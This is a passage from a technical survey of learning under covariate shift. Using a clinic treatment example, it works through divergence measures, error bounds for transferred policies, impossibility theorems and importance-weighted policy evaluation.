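Here d_H is the H-divergence, a simpler quantity that compares how often each rule assigns treatment in the two populations. The margin for the HΔH-divergence uses 2d in place of d. A class of linear rules on nine covariates has VC dimension d = 10, so at 95% confidence the margin for the HΔH-divergence is about 1.6 with 1,000 contexts from each population and 0.2 with 100,000. Since the divergence cannot exceed 2, a margin of 1.6 is almost useless as a guarantee. Mansour and colleagues replace the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random noise on the sample. This can give tighter margins because it depends on the data.

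One can estimate the H-divergence by training a classifier to tell source contexts from target contexts. If the best classifier in H mistakes a share e_P of the source contexts for target ones, and a share e_Q of the target contexts for source ones, the estimate is 2(1 − e_P − e_Q). For the clinic, the best classifier labels older patients as target and younger ones as source. It mislabels 10% of source patients and 20% of target patients, so the estimate is 2(1 − 0.1 − 0.2) = 1.4. If the best classifier does no better than chance, the estimate is 0.

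The measured distance depends on the classifier used to separate the two samples. In *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (2020), Redko, Morvant and colleagues show two intermingled samples that a linear classifier fails to separate and a nonlinear one separates fairly well. The same pair of populations can therefore be close for a simple policy class and far apart for a flexible one. Choosing a powerful classifier to be safe widens the margin of error, because its VC dimension is higher.

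Finding the best classifier is harder than collecting the samples. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, were the first to prove that computing the discrepancy distance is hard in general. Even for halfspaces, rules that divide contexts with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, the computation takes exponential time, according to *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026).

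In practice, analysts train an ordinary classifier, though a better one may exist. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that this gives only a lower bound on the H-divergence, which is in turn a lower bound on the HΔH-divergence, whereas their error guarantee needs an upper bound. A high estimate from enough data is therefore good evidence that two populations differ, but a low one may only mean that the classifier was too weak to detect a difference.

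Chandrasekaran and colleagues simplify the task by considering one trained classifier instead of every pair. They measure how often this classifier disagrees with each of a set of similar classifiers, and define the localised discrepancy as the largest increase in that rate from source to target. Suppose the clinic has learned "treat the younger only" and is confident that the right policy differs from it on at most 10% of source patients. "Treat everyone" is within this limit because it differs on exactly 10% of them. The two policies disagree on 80% of target patients, so the localised discrepancy is 0.7. If better source data lowered the limit to 5%, no other policy would qualify and the discrepancy would fall to 0.

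Klivans and colleagues' tests run efficiently for several types of classifier, provided that the source distribution has a known, convenient form such as a Gaussian. The target distribution can be anything. When the classifier combines several halfspaces, for example, the tests mainly check whether too many target contexts lie close to its decision boundary. Klivans and colleagues argue from known hardness results that some assumption about the source is necessary, because without one, even the decision to accept or reject a whole target population cannot be made efficiently for halfspaces.

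The Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Even neighbouring points are far apart there, so two samples from the same population look as if they came from different populations. Chen and Xia report that the standard estimate of their transport distance tends to be too high for this reason, and propose a corrected version.

### Do these numbers predict errors?

An early test by Ben-David and colleagues used Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware. They trained linear classifiers to recognise positive reviews of one kind of product and tested them on clothing reviews. The more easily another linear classifier could separate the source reviews from clothing reviews, the higher the error on clothing. The divergence estimated from this separability was useless as a numerical limit on the error, because for books and DVDs it alone was well above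 one half, the error rate of random guessing. The evidence is also thin, since the test used only one target and a handful of sources, and the setting was favourable because words of praise mean much the same for any product.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a correlation above 0.9 between estimated HΔH-divergence and error. The models they studied first score an image on concepts that people can understand, such as "striped" or "red", and then pick a class from those scores alone. Labelled examples of a concept often come from a different image collection than the one the model will be used on, so the concept detector is subject to covariate shift.

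The main test used four versions of synthetic pictures of coloured and textured shapes. The first, which was the actual task, had one object per picture. The second had several objects that all shared the concept, the third had several objects of which at least one had it, and the fourth consisted of abstract patterns. For every pairing of versions as source and target, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart from the internal activations of a fixed neural network. They converted its error rate into a divergence estimate and compared this with the difference between the concept detectors' error rates in source and target. A second test, with bird photographs and the general image collection Broden, gave a correlation above 0.85.

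The study's design helped to produce these high correlations. Four of the 16 pairings in the main test matched a version with itself, where both numbers should be close to zero, and such points raise a correlation. More importantly, in the paper's procedure, the detectors learned each concept from positive examples in the source and negative examples in the target. A detector could therefore do well in training by recognising which collection an image came from, much as the blood-test classifier in the first section could rely on age. This shortcut works better when the collections are easier to tell apart, so divergence and error would rise together for a reason that need not apply elsewhere.

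In a separate comparison in the paper, however, detectors trained on abstract patterns were right 77% of the time on the single-object task, compared with 70% for those trained on pictures whose objects all shared the concept, even though those pictures look more like the task. The final classification was nearly perfect whichever version the detectors were trained on, because the last step could compensate for faulty concept scores. The divergence therefore tracked errors in an intermediate step, and these errors had no visible effect on the model's final accuracy. Neither this study nor the one on product reviews tested policies that earn rewards.

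### The contexts that move may not be the ones where the policy errs

The change in the clinic's patients is the same for all three policies, yet regret rises for "treat everyone", stays at zero for "treat the younger only" and falls for "treat nobody". A divergence between P and Q is the same in all three cases because it does not depend on where a policy makes mistakes or how serious those mistakes are.

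The measured distance can also be large for reasons unrelated to rewards. Suppose the two clinics use different versions of a form, and the version number is part of the context. No context then occurs in both clinics, so the largest ratio is infinite, the total variation distance is 1, and the HΔH-divergence is 2 for any class whose rules can use the version number. Removing the version number fixes this, but only someone who knows that it has no bearing on the treatment can safely do so. Removing age would also make the clinics look alike, but it would turn a measurable covariate shift into a hidden concept shift.

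One remedy is to weight each disagreement between policies by its effect on reward. "Treat everyone" earns 1.7 more than "treat nobody" in the source but 0.4 less in the target. That is a change of 2.1, although the HΔH-divergence for those two rules is 0. But this calculation requires knowing the effect of treatment in each age group, and a clinic that knows those effects can calculate each policy's target value without measuring any distance.

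## What does good source performance guarantee when the distance is small?

A clinic may know how well a policy works for its own patients and how the target patients differ from them, but not which patients the policy makes mistakes on. It then can't calculate the policy's regret on the target patients, but it can find an upper bound. The simplest bounds take only a line or two to prove.

### Multiplying source regret by the density ratio

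Target regret is the sum of Q(x)ℓ(x) over all contexts, where ℓ(x) is the average reward the policy loses at x. Wherever the source has data, Q(x) = P(x)w(x), so

regret(π, Q) = Σ P(x) w(x) ℓ(x) ≤ (largest w) × regret(π, P).

For "treat everyone", the limit is 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, which equals the true target regret because all the policy's mistakes fall on older patients, who have the largest ratio. "Treat nobody" makes its mistakes on younger patients, and its limit of 8 × 1.8 = 14.4 is far above its true target regret of 0.4. Amortila and colleagues describe a bounded density ratio as the standard assumption in work on covariate shift.

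The proof requires that ℓ(x) is never negative, so it applies to regret against the oracle policy but not to regret against the best policy in a restricted class. For example, if the clinic must treat all patients alike, "treat everyone" has a regret of zero on the source and 0.4 on the target, both measured against the best policy in that class. A bound that multiplies source regret by a constant would wrongly limit the target regret to zero.

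The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality replaces the largest ratio with an average:

regret(π, Q) ≤ √(Σ P(x) w(x)²) × √(Σ P(x) ℓ(x)²).

The first factor is the square root of one plus the chi-squared divergence, which for the clinic is √6.44 ≈ 2.54. For "treat everyone", the second factor is √0.1 ≈ 0.32, so the product is about 0.80. The second bound improves on the first when a large ratio belongs to a rare context. In the earlier example, a rare combination of illnesses is 100 times as common in the target. If a policy loses 0.1 on every patient, the first bound allows a target regret of 10, while the second allows little more than the true 0.1.

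However, the clinic has to know the average squared loss to use this limit. If it knows only the source regret and that no patient loses more than 2, the average squared loss is at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and the limit for "treat everyone" rises to about 1.14. Halving this weaker limit requires cutting source regret to a quarter of its value.

### Adding a distance to source performance

Let g(x) be the policy's average reward at x. The change in its value is

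V(π, Q) − V(π, P) = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) g(x).

Turning the source population into the target means moving some patients to different contexts, and the share moved equals the total variation distance. Each move changes the reward by at most the range of g, its highest value minus its lowest. The policy's value therefore changes by at most the range times the total variation distance. Under "treat everyone" the range is 2 − (−1) = 3, so the bound is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, which equals the actual fall from 1.7 to −0.4. The bound is exact here because there are only two groups, so every patient moved goes from the highest value of g to the lowest. A clinic that knew only that effects lie between −10 and +10 would have to allow for a change of 14.

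The same argument applies to regret. "Treat everyone" loses 0 or 1 on each patient, so its target regret is at most 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. Unlike the density-ratio bounds, this bound stays finite when the source has no older patients, but only because it relies on an assumed limit on the loss for older patients. When a policy has zero source regret and the density ratio is finite, the density-ratio bound guarantees zero target regret, while an additive bound generally still allows some.

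Most of the results in Redko and colleagues' survey are additive, and most of those include a term that nobody can estimate from source data and target contexts. The constants also vary. The first theorem of Ben-David and colleagues adds the L1 divergence, which is twice the total variation distance and gives a useless upper bound of 1.5 on the target error of "treat everyone". *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) adds the total variation distance once when comparing a learned rule with the best source error, and twice when comparing it with the best target error, because the second comparison converts target error to source error and back.

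If g changes by at most L per unit of distance between contexts, the policy's value changes by at most L times the Wasserstein distance, which for the clinic is again 2.1. But g depends on the policy as well as on the treatment. Suppose the treatment's effect falls steadily from +2 at age 40 to −1 at age 75, reaching zero at about 63. If the policy stops treatment at 63, the reward declines smoothly to zero. If it stops treatment at 50, the reward drops from 1.14 to zero on a patient's fiftieth birthday, which is too abrupt a change for any modest value of L.

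Chen and Xia add a term for concept shift to a bound of this kind. To test it, they trained a network on 60 enzyme families to predict the temperature at which enzymes lose their structure, then applied it to 120 other families. The estimated bounds generally lay just above the actual errors. On PACS, a collection of images in different artistic styles, the bounds were much looser but still followed the trend in the errors. Estimating the concept-shift term requires labelled target data, however, and the same data can be used to measure the target error directly, so the method is better suited to explaining a failure than to ruling one out in advance.

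### The classification bound and its hidden term

The best-known bound for classifiers, by Ben-David and colleagues, uses the HΔH-divergence instead of total variation. Applying it to the clinic means counting each wrong treatment choice as one error, however much it harms the patient.

Let h* be the rule in the class H with the smallest sum of source and target errors, and call that sum λ. The proof follows a rule h from target to source in three steps:

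1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the source plus half the HΔH-divergence, by the definition of the divergence.
3. Their disagreement in the source is at most the sum of their source errors, since at least one of them must be wrong wherever they differ.

Adding these up gives

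target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ.

If H contains only the two uniform rules, the divergence is zero. "Treat everyone" is wrong for 10% of source patients and 80% of target patients, a sum of 0.9. The sum for "treat nobody" is 1.1, so λ is the smaller sum, 0.9. The bound for "treat everyone" is then 0.1 + 0 + 0.9 = 1.0, which rules out nothing. If H contains all four rules, λ is zero because "treat the younger only" makes no errors on source or target patients, but half the divergence is 0.7. The bound for "treat everyone" becomes 0.1 + 0.7 + 0 = 0.8, which equals its true target error.

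| Policy | Source error | Bound, two uniform rules | Bound, all four rules | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Treat nobody | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Treat the younger only | 0 | not in the class | 0.7 | 0 |

Adding rules to a class can lower λ but never raise it, and can raise the divergence but never lower it, so a larger class may tighten or loosen the bound. Here it tightened the bound slightly, but the bound is still 0.7 for a policy that makes no mistakes, which makes it a poor guide to any particular policy's error. Because the bound adds the same amount to every rule's source error, it ranks policies exactly as the source data do. It therefore limits how high target error can be without predicting which policies will do worse after the shift.

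The divergence depends only on contexts, but λ also depends on outcomes in both populations. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that a learner with enough labelled target data to estimate λ would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiment on product reviews, they assumed λ was negligible because the same words of praise suit most products. Under covariate shift, an analyst whose source covers every target context could estimate λ by reweighting source outcomes, but the same reweighting would estimate the policy's target error directly. The bound is most useful when the analyst has some other reason to believe one rule in the class works well in both populations.

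Unpredictable outcomes make λ larger. Suppose the two populations are identical, and the best rule is wrong about 20% of patients because some respond unlike others of their age. The bound for that rule is 0.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.6, three times its actual error. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2018) compares this bound with one by Mansour and colleagues that avoids the problem. The alternative limits how far a rule's target error exceeds the best in its class, and replaces λ with how often the best source rule and the best target rule disagree on the source population. In this example, it gives the correct error of 0.2. It does worse for the clinic with two uniform rules, because the best source rule and the best target rule disagree about every patient, and the limit on the error of "treat everyone" is 0.2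 + 1 = 1.2.

Replacing λ with a measure of concept shift, which is zero under covariate shift, does not give a valid bound for every class of rules. Chen and Xia quote such a bound from Zhao and colleagues (2019) and state it for any class. The two uniform rules are a counterexample. Their divergence is zero and there is no concept shift, so the bound implies that the target error of "treat everyone" is at most 0.1, but that error is 0.8. The replacement is valid if the class contains the correct rule, but then λ is also zero.

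### What finite samples add

When the clinic has samples instead of full populations, Ben-David and colleagues' bound must also include a sampling margin for the HΔH-divergence, and another for the source error if the clinic estimates that too. For linear rules on nine covariates, with 1,000 contexts from each population, the divergence's margin was about 1.6. The bound uses half the divergence, so it adds half this margin, but about 0.8 is still too much to add to an error rate.

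The paper does not try to evaluate the full bound on its product reviews, because there was far too little data. The classifiers used 1,600 words and word pairs, giving a VC dimension of 1,601, and there were between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each product. With these numbers, the margin alone would have been between 9 and 10.

Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, use φ-divergences to derive a family of bounds that still include λ. In one of them, the distance term is the square root of twice a Kullback–Leibler-type divergence, which compares the chosen rule with the others in the class and never exceeds the ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence. For "treat everyone" and the four clinic rules, it equals the ordinary value of 1.36, so the distance term is √2.72 ≈ 1.65, more than twice the 0.7 from the HΔH-divergence. The paper's improvements are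 a localised version of the bound, which tightens faster as samples grow, and training methods based on the new divergences, which outperform an earlier method of the same type on three benchmarks.

### Bounding one policy instead of a whole class

The HΔH-divergence is based on the worst pair of rules in the class, although a clinic will use only one policy. Germain and colleagues use an average instead. Their learner puts weights on the rules and draws one at random for each decision, and their distance is the change from source to target in how often two such draws disagree. With equal weights on "treat everyone" and "treat the younger only", the disagreement rate rises from 0.05 in the source to 0.4 in the target, so the distance is 0.35, half the worst-case figure. According to Redko and colleagues' survey, Germain and colleagues' original bound still had a term that nobody could estimate.

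Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with an already trained classifier on source contexts and disagree with it on target contexts. The critic's disagreement discrepancy is its rate of disagreement with the classifier on target contexts minus its rate on source contexts. If the critic were the correct rule, this difference would equal the rise in the classifier's error from source to target. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the correct rule's discrepancy is no larger than the critic's, because the correct rule was not chosen to make the classifier fail on target contexts. The target error is then at most the source error plus the critic's discrepancy, plus a sampling margin that does not depend on the VC dimension. With 1,000 held-out examples from each population,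 the margin is about 0.09 at 95% confidence.

The assumption takes the place of λ. For "treat everyone", the best critic among the four clinic rules is "treat the younger only", with a discrepancy of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the bound is again 0.8. If the only possible critic is "treat nobody", the discrepancy is zero and the bound is 0.1, which looks reassuring but is false, because the true error is far higher. The older bound for this class was useless but still true.

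The assumption held up well in tests on 11 image datasets. When critics used all of a network's internal features, the bound was never below the actual error, but exceeded it by 28 percentage points on average. Critics that used only the network's output scores reduced the average gap to 15 points, and the bound still held in 99% of cases. Four existing methods of predicting error without target labels had average gaps of only 7 to 11 points, but they underestimated the error in 70% to 88% of cases. These figures exclude networks trained to represent source and target data similarly. Such training limits the discrepancy a critic can find but doesn't necessarily reduce errors, and the output-score bound held for only 75% of those networks.

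Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, point out that the critic receives conflicting training signals wherever source and target overlap. Their version ignores disagreement in the overlap, and it produced tighter bounds on real datasets while remaining reliable. It also makes an assumption that is strong under covariate shift, namely that within the overlap the classifier's errors contribute no more to its target error than to its source error. At the clinic, both age groups occur in both populations, so the overlap could include everyone, yet errors on older patients contribute 0.1 in the source and 0.8 in the target. Excluding the overlap completely would give "treat everyone" a bound of 0.1. In practice, Mishra and Liu weight each target context by a separate classifier's estimate of the probability that it came from the target. With equal samples, this weight would be about 0.89 for older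 patients, so training would still push the critic to disagree about them.

A poorly trained critic also makes the bound too low. Counting disagreements gives no gradient to train on, so researchers use smooth substitutes. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, Rosenfeld and Garg's substitute can miss the largest discrepancy even with unlimited data. The critic should disagree wherever a context is more common in the target than in the source, but with ten classes the substitute favours agreement until the context is 1.8 times as common. Marchant and colleagues' replacement penalises only the probability that the critic gives to the original classifier's answer, however the rest is divided. It found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. Even so,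 bounds that were meant to fail very rarely still failed more often than they should have. The old and new substitutes are equivalent for a choice between treating and not treating, so the correction matters only for policies with three or more actions.

### The tightest limit that source performance can give

All these bounds try to limit the same quantity. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, define it as the weak modulus of transfer:

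δ(ε) = the largest target regret of any rule in the class whose source regret is at most ε.

Both regrets are relative to the best rule in the class. By definition, no smaller limit can hold for every rule with that source performance. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that many established distance measures give limits at least as large.

For the four clinic rules, the modulus is zero while ε is below 0.1, because only "treat the younger only" has source regret that low. It jumps to 0.8 at ε = 0.1, where "treat everyone" also qualifies. If the clinic may also treat a random fraction of each age group, the modulus rises continuously instead. Up to ε = 0.1, the worst policy errs only by treating older patients, so δ(ε) = 8ε. Beyond that, every older patient is already receiving the wrong treatment and further errors can only affect younger patients, so the slope drops to 0.22. Multiplying source regret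 by the largest density ratio therefore gives the right worst-case target regret for a policy that is nearly perfect in the source, but greatly overstates it for a poor one.

With only the two uniform rules, δ(0) is 0.4. A policy with the best possible source performance can therefore still have a target regret of 0.4, even though the HΔH-divergence is zero.

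## What can no learner guarantee?

The bounds in the previous section apply to a policy that has already been chosen. A learner might do better by using the target contexts to choose its policy. But impossibility results limit what any learner, however sophisticated, can guarantee from source data and target contexts without target outcomes.

### Two worlds with the same data

When the source clinic has only younger patients, its data are equally consistent with a treatment effect of −1 or +2 on older patients, so the learner has no basis for acting differently in the two cases. If 80% of target patients are older, treating them gives a target regret of 0.8 when the effect is −1, and leaving them untreated gives a regret of 1.6 when it is +2. Treating a random two thirds of them gives a regret of 0.53 in either case, and no learner can guarantee less, even with unlimited source data.

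The published theorems are about classifiers, but they also apply to policies. In a problem with two actions, where the right one earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, a classifier that predicts which action is right is a policy, and its error rate is its regret. Observing the reward for one action also shows what the other would have earned, so a policy learner has the same information as a classifier with correct labels. These classification problems are therefore a special case of policy learning, and any guarantee that is impossible for them is impossible for policy learning in general.

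Now suppose that no target context occurs in the source, and compare two possible worlds. Action 1 is right in every target context in the first world, and action 0 is right in every target context in the second. Any policy the learner picks is wrong about each target context in exactly one of these worlds, so its two error rates add up to 1 and at least one of them is ½ or more. Because the data follow the same distribution in both worlds, there is at least one world in which the learner's error is at least ½ with probability at least ½. Tossing a coin for each patient gives an expected error of ½ without any data.

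Restricting the policy class helps only if the class links the missing contexts to those in the source. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives an example with rules that divide a plane by a straight line through the origin. The source contains two opposite points, u and −u, and the target also contains v and −v, which lie in another direction. Every rule gives opposite labels to opposite points, so the label of u determines that of −u. It does not determine the label of v, because the line can pass on either side of v. The paper's method may leave such points unclassified.

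### Covariate shift plus one other assumption

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, use pairs of worlds like these to test whether three assumptions are enough for learning: covariate shift, a small HΔH-divergence and a small λ (the lowest combined source and target error of any rule in the class). A small divergence and a small λ together keep target error low, by the classification bound in the previous section. The paper proves that covariate shift with only one of them is not enough. In each case there are source and target context distributions for which every learner can fail. For any learner and any sample sizes, some assignment of right actions gives a target error of at least ½ with probability at least ½.

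In the simplest example, contexts are points on a line between 0 and 1. Source contexts lie at odd multiples of a small number ξ, where the right action is 0 (do not treat). Target contexts lie at even multiples, starting from 0, where the right action is 1 (treat). The policy class contains threshold rules, which treat everyone below a cut-off. No context occurs in both populations, so none can have two different right actions, and covariate shift therefore holds.

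With ξ = 2/23, there are six source contexts and six target contexts, each equally likely within its population. Two threshold rules disagree on the contexts between their cut-offs. Because source and target contexts alternate along the line, the numbers of each between any two cut-offs differ by at most one. The disagreement rates in source and target therefore differ by at most 1/6, and the HΔH-divergence, which is twice the largest such difference, is 2 × 1/6 = 1/3.

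A policy with a cut-off at or below ξ makes no source errors. But it treats no target patients except possibly those at 0, so it is wrong in at least five of the six target contexts. Raising the cut-off above ξ doesn't reduce the combined error, because the policy gets another source context wrong before it gets another target context right. The lowest combined error, λ, is therefore 5/6.

With n contexts of each kind, the divergence is 2/n, while λ and the lowest target error of a source-optimal rule are both 1 − 1/n. For n = 500, the divergence is 0.004, yet every source-optimal rule is wrong in at least 99.8% of target contexts. Since n is about 1/(2ξ), the divergence is roughly 4ξ and λ is roughly 1 − 2ξ. Ben-David and colleagues give ξ and 1 − ξ, and Redko and colleagues repeat these values in their survey. This mistake does not affect the conclusion, because the divergence still approaches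 zero as the target error approaches one.

This example shows that a learner that picks the best source rule can fail. To show that every learner can fail, the proof adds a second world where the right action is 0 at the even multiples too. In that world, "treat nobody" is right everywhere and λ is zero. The learner gets the same data in both worlds, so it cannot determine whether to treat the target patients, even when the divergence is small and covariate shift holds.

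The theorem for a small λ uses a target that lies entirely in the last 5% of the line, with its contexts again interleaved among the source ones. In the source, treatment is right for the first 85% of patients, wrong for the next 10% and right for the last 5%. If all target patients should be treated, treating everyone errs on only 10% of the source and none of the target. If no target patients should be treated, treating only patients below a cut-off of 0.85 errs on only 5% of the source and none of the target. The class contains both rules, but the learner can't determine which one suits the target.

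Most work on covariate shift excludes cases like this one, where source and target have no contexts in common. But Ben-David and colleagues argue that giving the missing contexts a tiny probability in the source changes little. If that probability is one in a billion, a million source records have only about a 0.1% chance of including any of those contexts. Unlimited source data would now identify the right actions, but for any sample size fixed in advance, a small enough probability leads to nearly the same failure.

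The paper calls the covariate shift assumption "in a sense irrelevant" to this kind of guarantee, because it can't replace either of the other two assumptions and adds nothing once both hold. That conclusion depends on using the HΔH-divergence to measure how close two populations are. When the density ratio has a modest upper limit, the source contains a reasonable amount of data on every target context, and the covariate shift assumption makes those data directly relevant. Even then, a learner may need an impractically large amount of data.

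### A density ratio of at most 2

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) studies a problem that looks almost trivial. The source is uniform over N contexts. Treating is right in a hidden half of them and wrong in the other half. The target is uniform over one of these halves, so the density ratio is 2 inside that half and 0 outside it. The policy class contains only "treat everyone" and "treat nobody", one of which is perfect in the target. The HΔH-divergence is zero, and a single target outcome would show which policy is right.

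The learner has source records that show the right action, and target contexts without outcomes. The contexts are arbitrary labels with no similarity between them, so the learner can only guess the right action for the target until it finds a context that occurs in both samples. If treatment was right for that context in the source, it is right for everyone in the target.

With s source records and t target contexts, the chance of no match is about e^(−st/N), so matches become likely once both sample sizes are around the square root of N. In the birthday paradox, the number of pairs likewise grows with the square of the group's size, so 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday.

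Let ε be the tolerated error rate and δ the tolerated probability of exceeding it. As Redko and colleagues state the theorem, no learner can meet these limits for every problem of this kind if

s + t < √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) N).

Forty yes-or-no questions on a medical form give about 10¹² possible contexts. With that many contexts and ε + δ = 0.1, a learner needs at least about 894,000 samples. Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, proves the result with different constants, which give a minimum of about 833,000. Neither minimum is enough here. A learner that guesses when it finds no match would need about 1.27 million samples of each kind, 2.5 million in total, to choose the wrong rule only 10% of the time.

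Since the chance of a match depends on s × t, more target contexts can make up for a shortage of source records. With 1,000 source records, the learner would need about 1.6 billion target contexts. Ben-David and Urner also describe more general settings where most of the large sample can be target contexts, which are often much cheaper to collect than outcomes.

The problem is hard because the learner does not know the density ratios. The target consists of half the contexts, and half of all source records come from that half. If the learner knew which records these were, one of them would be enough to solve the problem, and ten source records would almost certainly include one. Urner concludes that a learner needs prohibitively large samples to estimate the ratios well enough for this purpose.

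The result is consistent with the density-ratio bound, which here limits target regret to twice the source regret. Each uniform rule is wrong for half of the source, so the bound allows a target regret of 1. A policy with almost no source regret would also do well in the target, but the learner would have to discover the right action separately in nearly all N contexts to find one.

Sometimes a learner needs target contexts even when it knows the right action everywhere. Redko and colleagues describe a theorem for rules with straight-line boundaries, and a version with one covariate shows why. Suppose a treatment helps patients with low or high blood pressure but harms those in between, and the clinic must use a single cut-off, treating either everyone above it or everyone below it. Each group makes up a third of the source. The target is an equal mix of either low and middle patients or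 middle and high patients.

The density ratio never exceeds 1.5, but every cut-off rule is wrong for at least one of the three groups. A clinic that has not seen the target contexts can't know which group is absent there, and so which group it can get wrong without adding to its error. In at least one of the two targets, the clinic's error is ½ or more with probability at least ½, although some cut-off would make no errors there. More source records would not help, because the clinic already knows everything it could learn from them.

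### Similar patients and the number of covariates

Similar patients often respond similarly to treatment, so Urner extends the lower bound to problems where the right action cannot change too abruptly between contexts. If each of d covariates is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and two contexts can require different actions only when they are at least 1/L apart, every pattern of right actions is still possible on a grid with spacing 1/L. The grid has (L + 1)^d points, and this number replaces N in the bound.

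With L = 9 and twelve covariates, the grid has 10¹² points and the minimum is again about 833,000 samples. With two covariates, the grid has 100 points and the minimum drops to about seven samples. Smoothness therefore greatly reduces the number of samples needed when there are few covariates, but not when there are many.

Under similar assumptions, a learner can succeed without any target data. If right actions vary smoothly and no region is much more common in the target than in the source, it can copy the right action from the most similar source patient. According to Redko and colleagues, the number of source records that guarantees an error of at most ε grows as (1/ε)^(d + 1), where d is the number of covariates. Halving ε therefore multiplies that number by 8 for two covariates and by 8,192 for twelve.

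Ben-David and Urner also analyse a method for problems with a margin, or clear gap, between contexts that require different actions. It divides the space into small boxes, discards source records from boxes that contain no target contexts, and picks the rule in the class that best fits the remaining records. The number of source records needed depends on the class's VC dimension and on how the two populations' probabilities compare within the boxes, but not on the number of possible contexts. However, the target sample must include contexts from most of the boxes where target patients are common. For a margin of 0.1, there are 225 boxes with two covariates and about 3 × 10¹⁸ with twelve. Real data may occupy only a small fraction of those boxes, but the general guarantee doesn't assume this.

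### Are these only worst cases?

An impossibility theorem shows that each learner fails on some problem, but not whether anyone will ever face that problem. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) argues that worst-case analysis gives too much weight to hard but rare problems. It instead assumes a probability distribution over the problems a learner might face and judges the learner by its average error over that distribution. The learner with the lowest average error picks, for each target context, the action most likely to be right given the source data and the target contexts.

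In one of their examples, contexts lie on a circle, and a line through its centre in a random direction separates the two right actions. The source covers a quarter of the circle. If the target is the opposite quarter, the best learner makes no errors, even though the source and target share no contexts, because opposite points always require opposite actions. A neighbouring quarter is harder. The line crosses it half the time, and the learner can then tell from the source only that the line is somewhere in the target. If it guesses the middle, it is wrong for a quarter of the target on average, so the average error over all lines is 0.125. The worst-case error is 0.5. The Wasserstein distance from the source is larger for the opposite quarter, even though that target is easier.

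In another example, a learner can find the boundary from the target contexts. Two clinics' instruments give different readings for the same blood marker, and a treatment helps patients whose readings are above their own clinic's midpoint. The second clinic's readings show where its midpoint is, and one informative source record shows which side to treat. The best learner makes no errors, even though the density ratio is infinite and the HΔH-divergence is large.

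These examples are good evidence that a large measured distance need not prevent transfer. They work because the learner knows in advance how source, target and right actions are related. Averaging does not help a learner without that knowledge, because if the two worlds with opposite right actions are equally likely, every learner has an average error of exactly ½. Hard cases are not rare in Ben-David and Urner's problem either, since a typical random draw of the hidden halves is as difficult as any other. The dispute is therefore about which problems occur in practice, which we can't determine by mathematics. Dong and colleagues' method is hard to use in full because, as they accept, practitioners often cannot specify the distribution over problems precisely.

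The clinic with two age groups avoids the birthday problem because even a moderate sample contains many patients from each group. A clinic that records forty characteristics could do nearly as well if it knew that only two or three of them affected who should receive treatment. In other problems, such as judging product reviews, we can expect one rule to work in both populations.

A smoothness assumption can also support decisions slightly beyond the range of a clinic's data. Suppose again that the treatment's effect falls steadily from +2 at age 40 to −1 at age 75, but that the source contains nobody over 70. The effect at 70 is about −0.57. If doctors are confident that the effect changes by at most 0.1 a year at older ages too, it must stay negative until almost 76, so the clinic can safely withhold treatment up to then. For an 85-year-old, the same assumption allows any effect from −2.07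 to +0.93, so the right action remains unknown.

Source records can show how quickly the effect changes up to age 70, but not whether it changes faster after that. The same problem applies to any assumption that determines an action when the data do not. Such an assumption rules out a possible world that fits the source data and target contexts as well as the worlds it allows, so those data cannot test the assumption.

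## Can source data be corrected to represent the target?

A clinic's records often include every kind of target patient, but in the wrong proportions. The clinic can then correct the proportions instead of making assumptions about kinds of patients it has never seen. Suppose it has n source records, each with a context x_i, an action a_i and a reward r_i, and t target contexts z_1, …, z_t without outcomes. It wants to estimate V(π, Q), the value of a policy π for the target patients, and then choose the policy with the highest estimate.

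### Three ways to estimate a policy's target value

The direct method fits a model m̂(x, a) of the average reward to the source records and applies it to the target patients:

V̂_direct = (1/t) Σ_j Σ_a π(a|z_j) m̂(z_j, a).

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the outcome model. Liu and colleagues point out that this model is trained on source patients who received a particular action but has to predict outcomes for all target patients, so it may extrapolate badly.

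Importance weighting needs no outcome model. It multiplies each source reward by the number of times more common that pair of context and action would be in the target under π:

V̂_weighted = (1/n) Σ_i u_i r_i, where u_i = w(x_i) × π(a_i|x_i)/β(a_i|x_i).

Weighting can estimate the value of "treat everyone" from the 1,000 records of doctors who treated half of the younger patients and a tenth of the older ones. The 450 treated younger patients each get a weight of 0.44, the 10 treated older patients each get a weight of 80, and untreated patients get a weight of zero. If each treated patient's reward equals the average for their age group, the younger patients contribute 0.4 to the estimate and the older ones −0.8, which gives the correct value of −0.4.

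Kato and colleagues combine the two methods, as do Liu and colleagues for the choice between treating and not treating:

V̂_combined = V̂_direct + (1/n) Σ_i u_i (r_i − m̂(x_i, a_i)).
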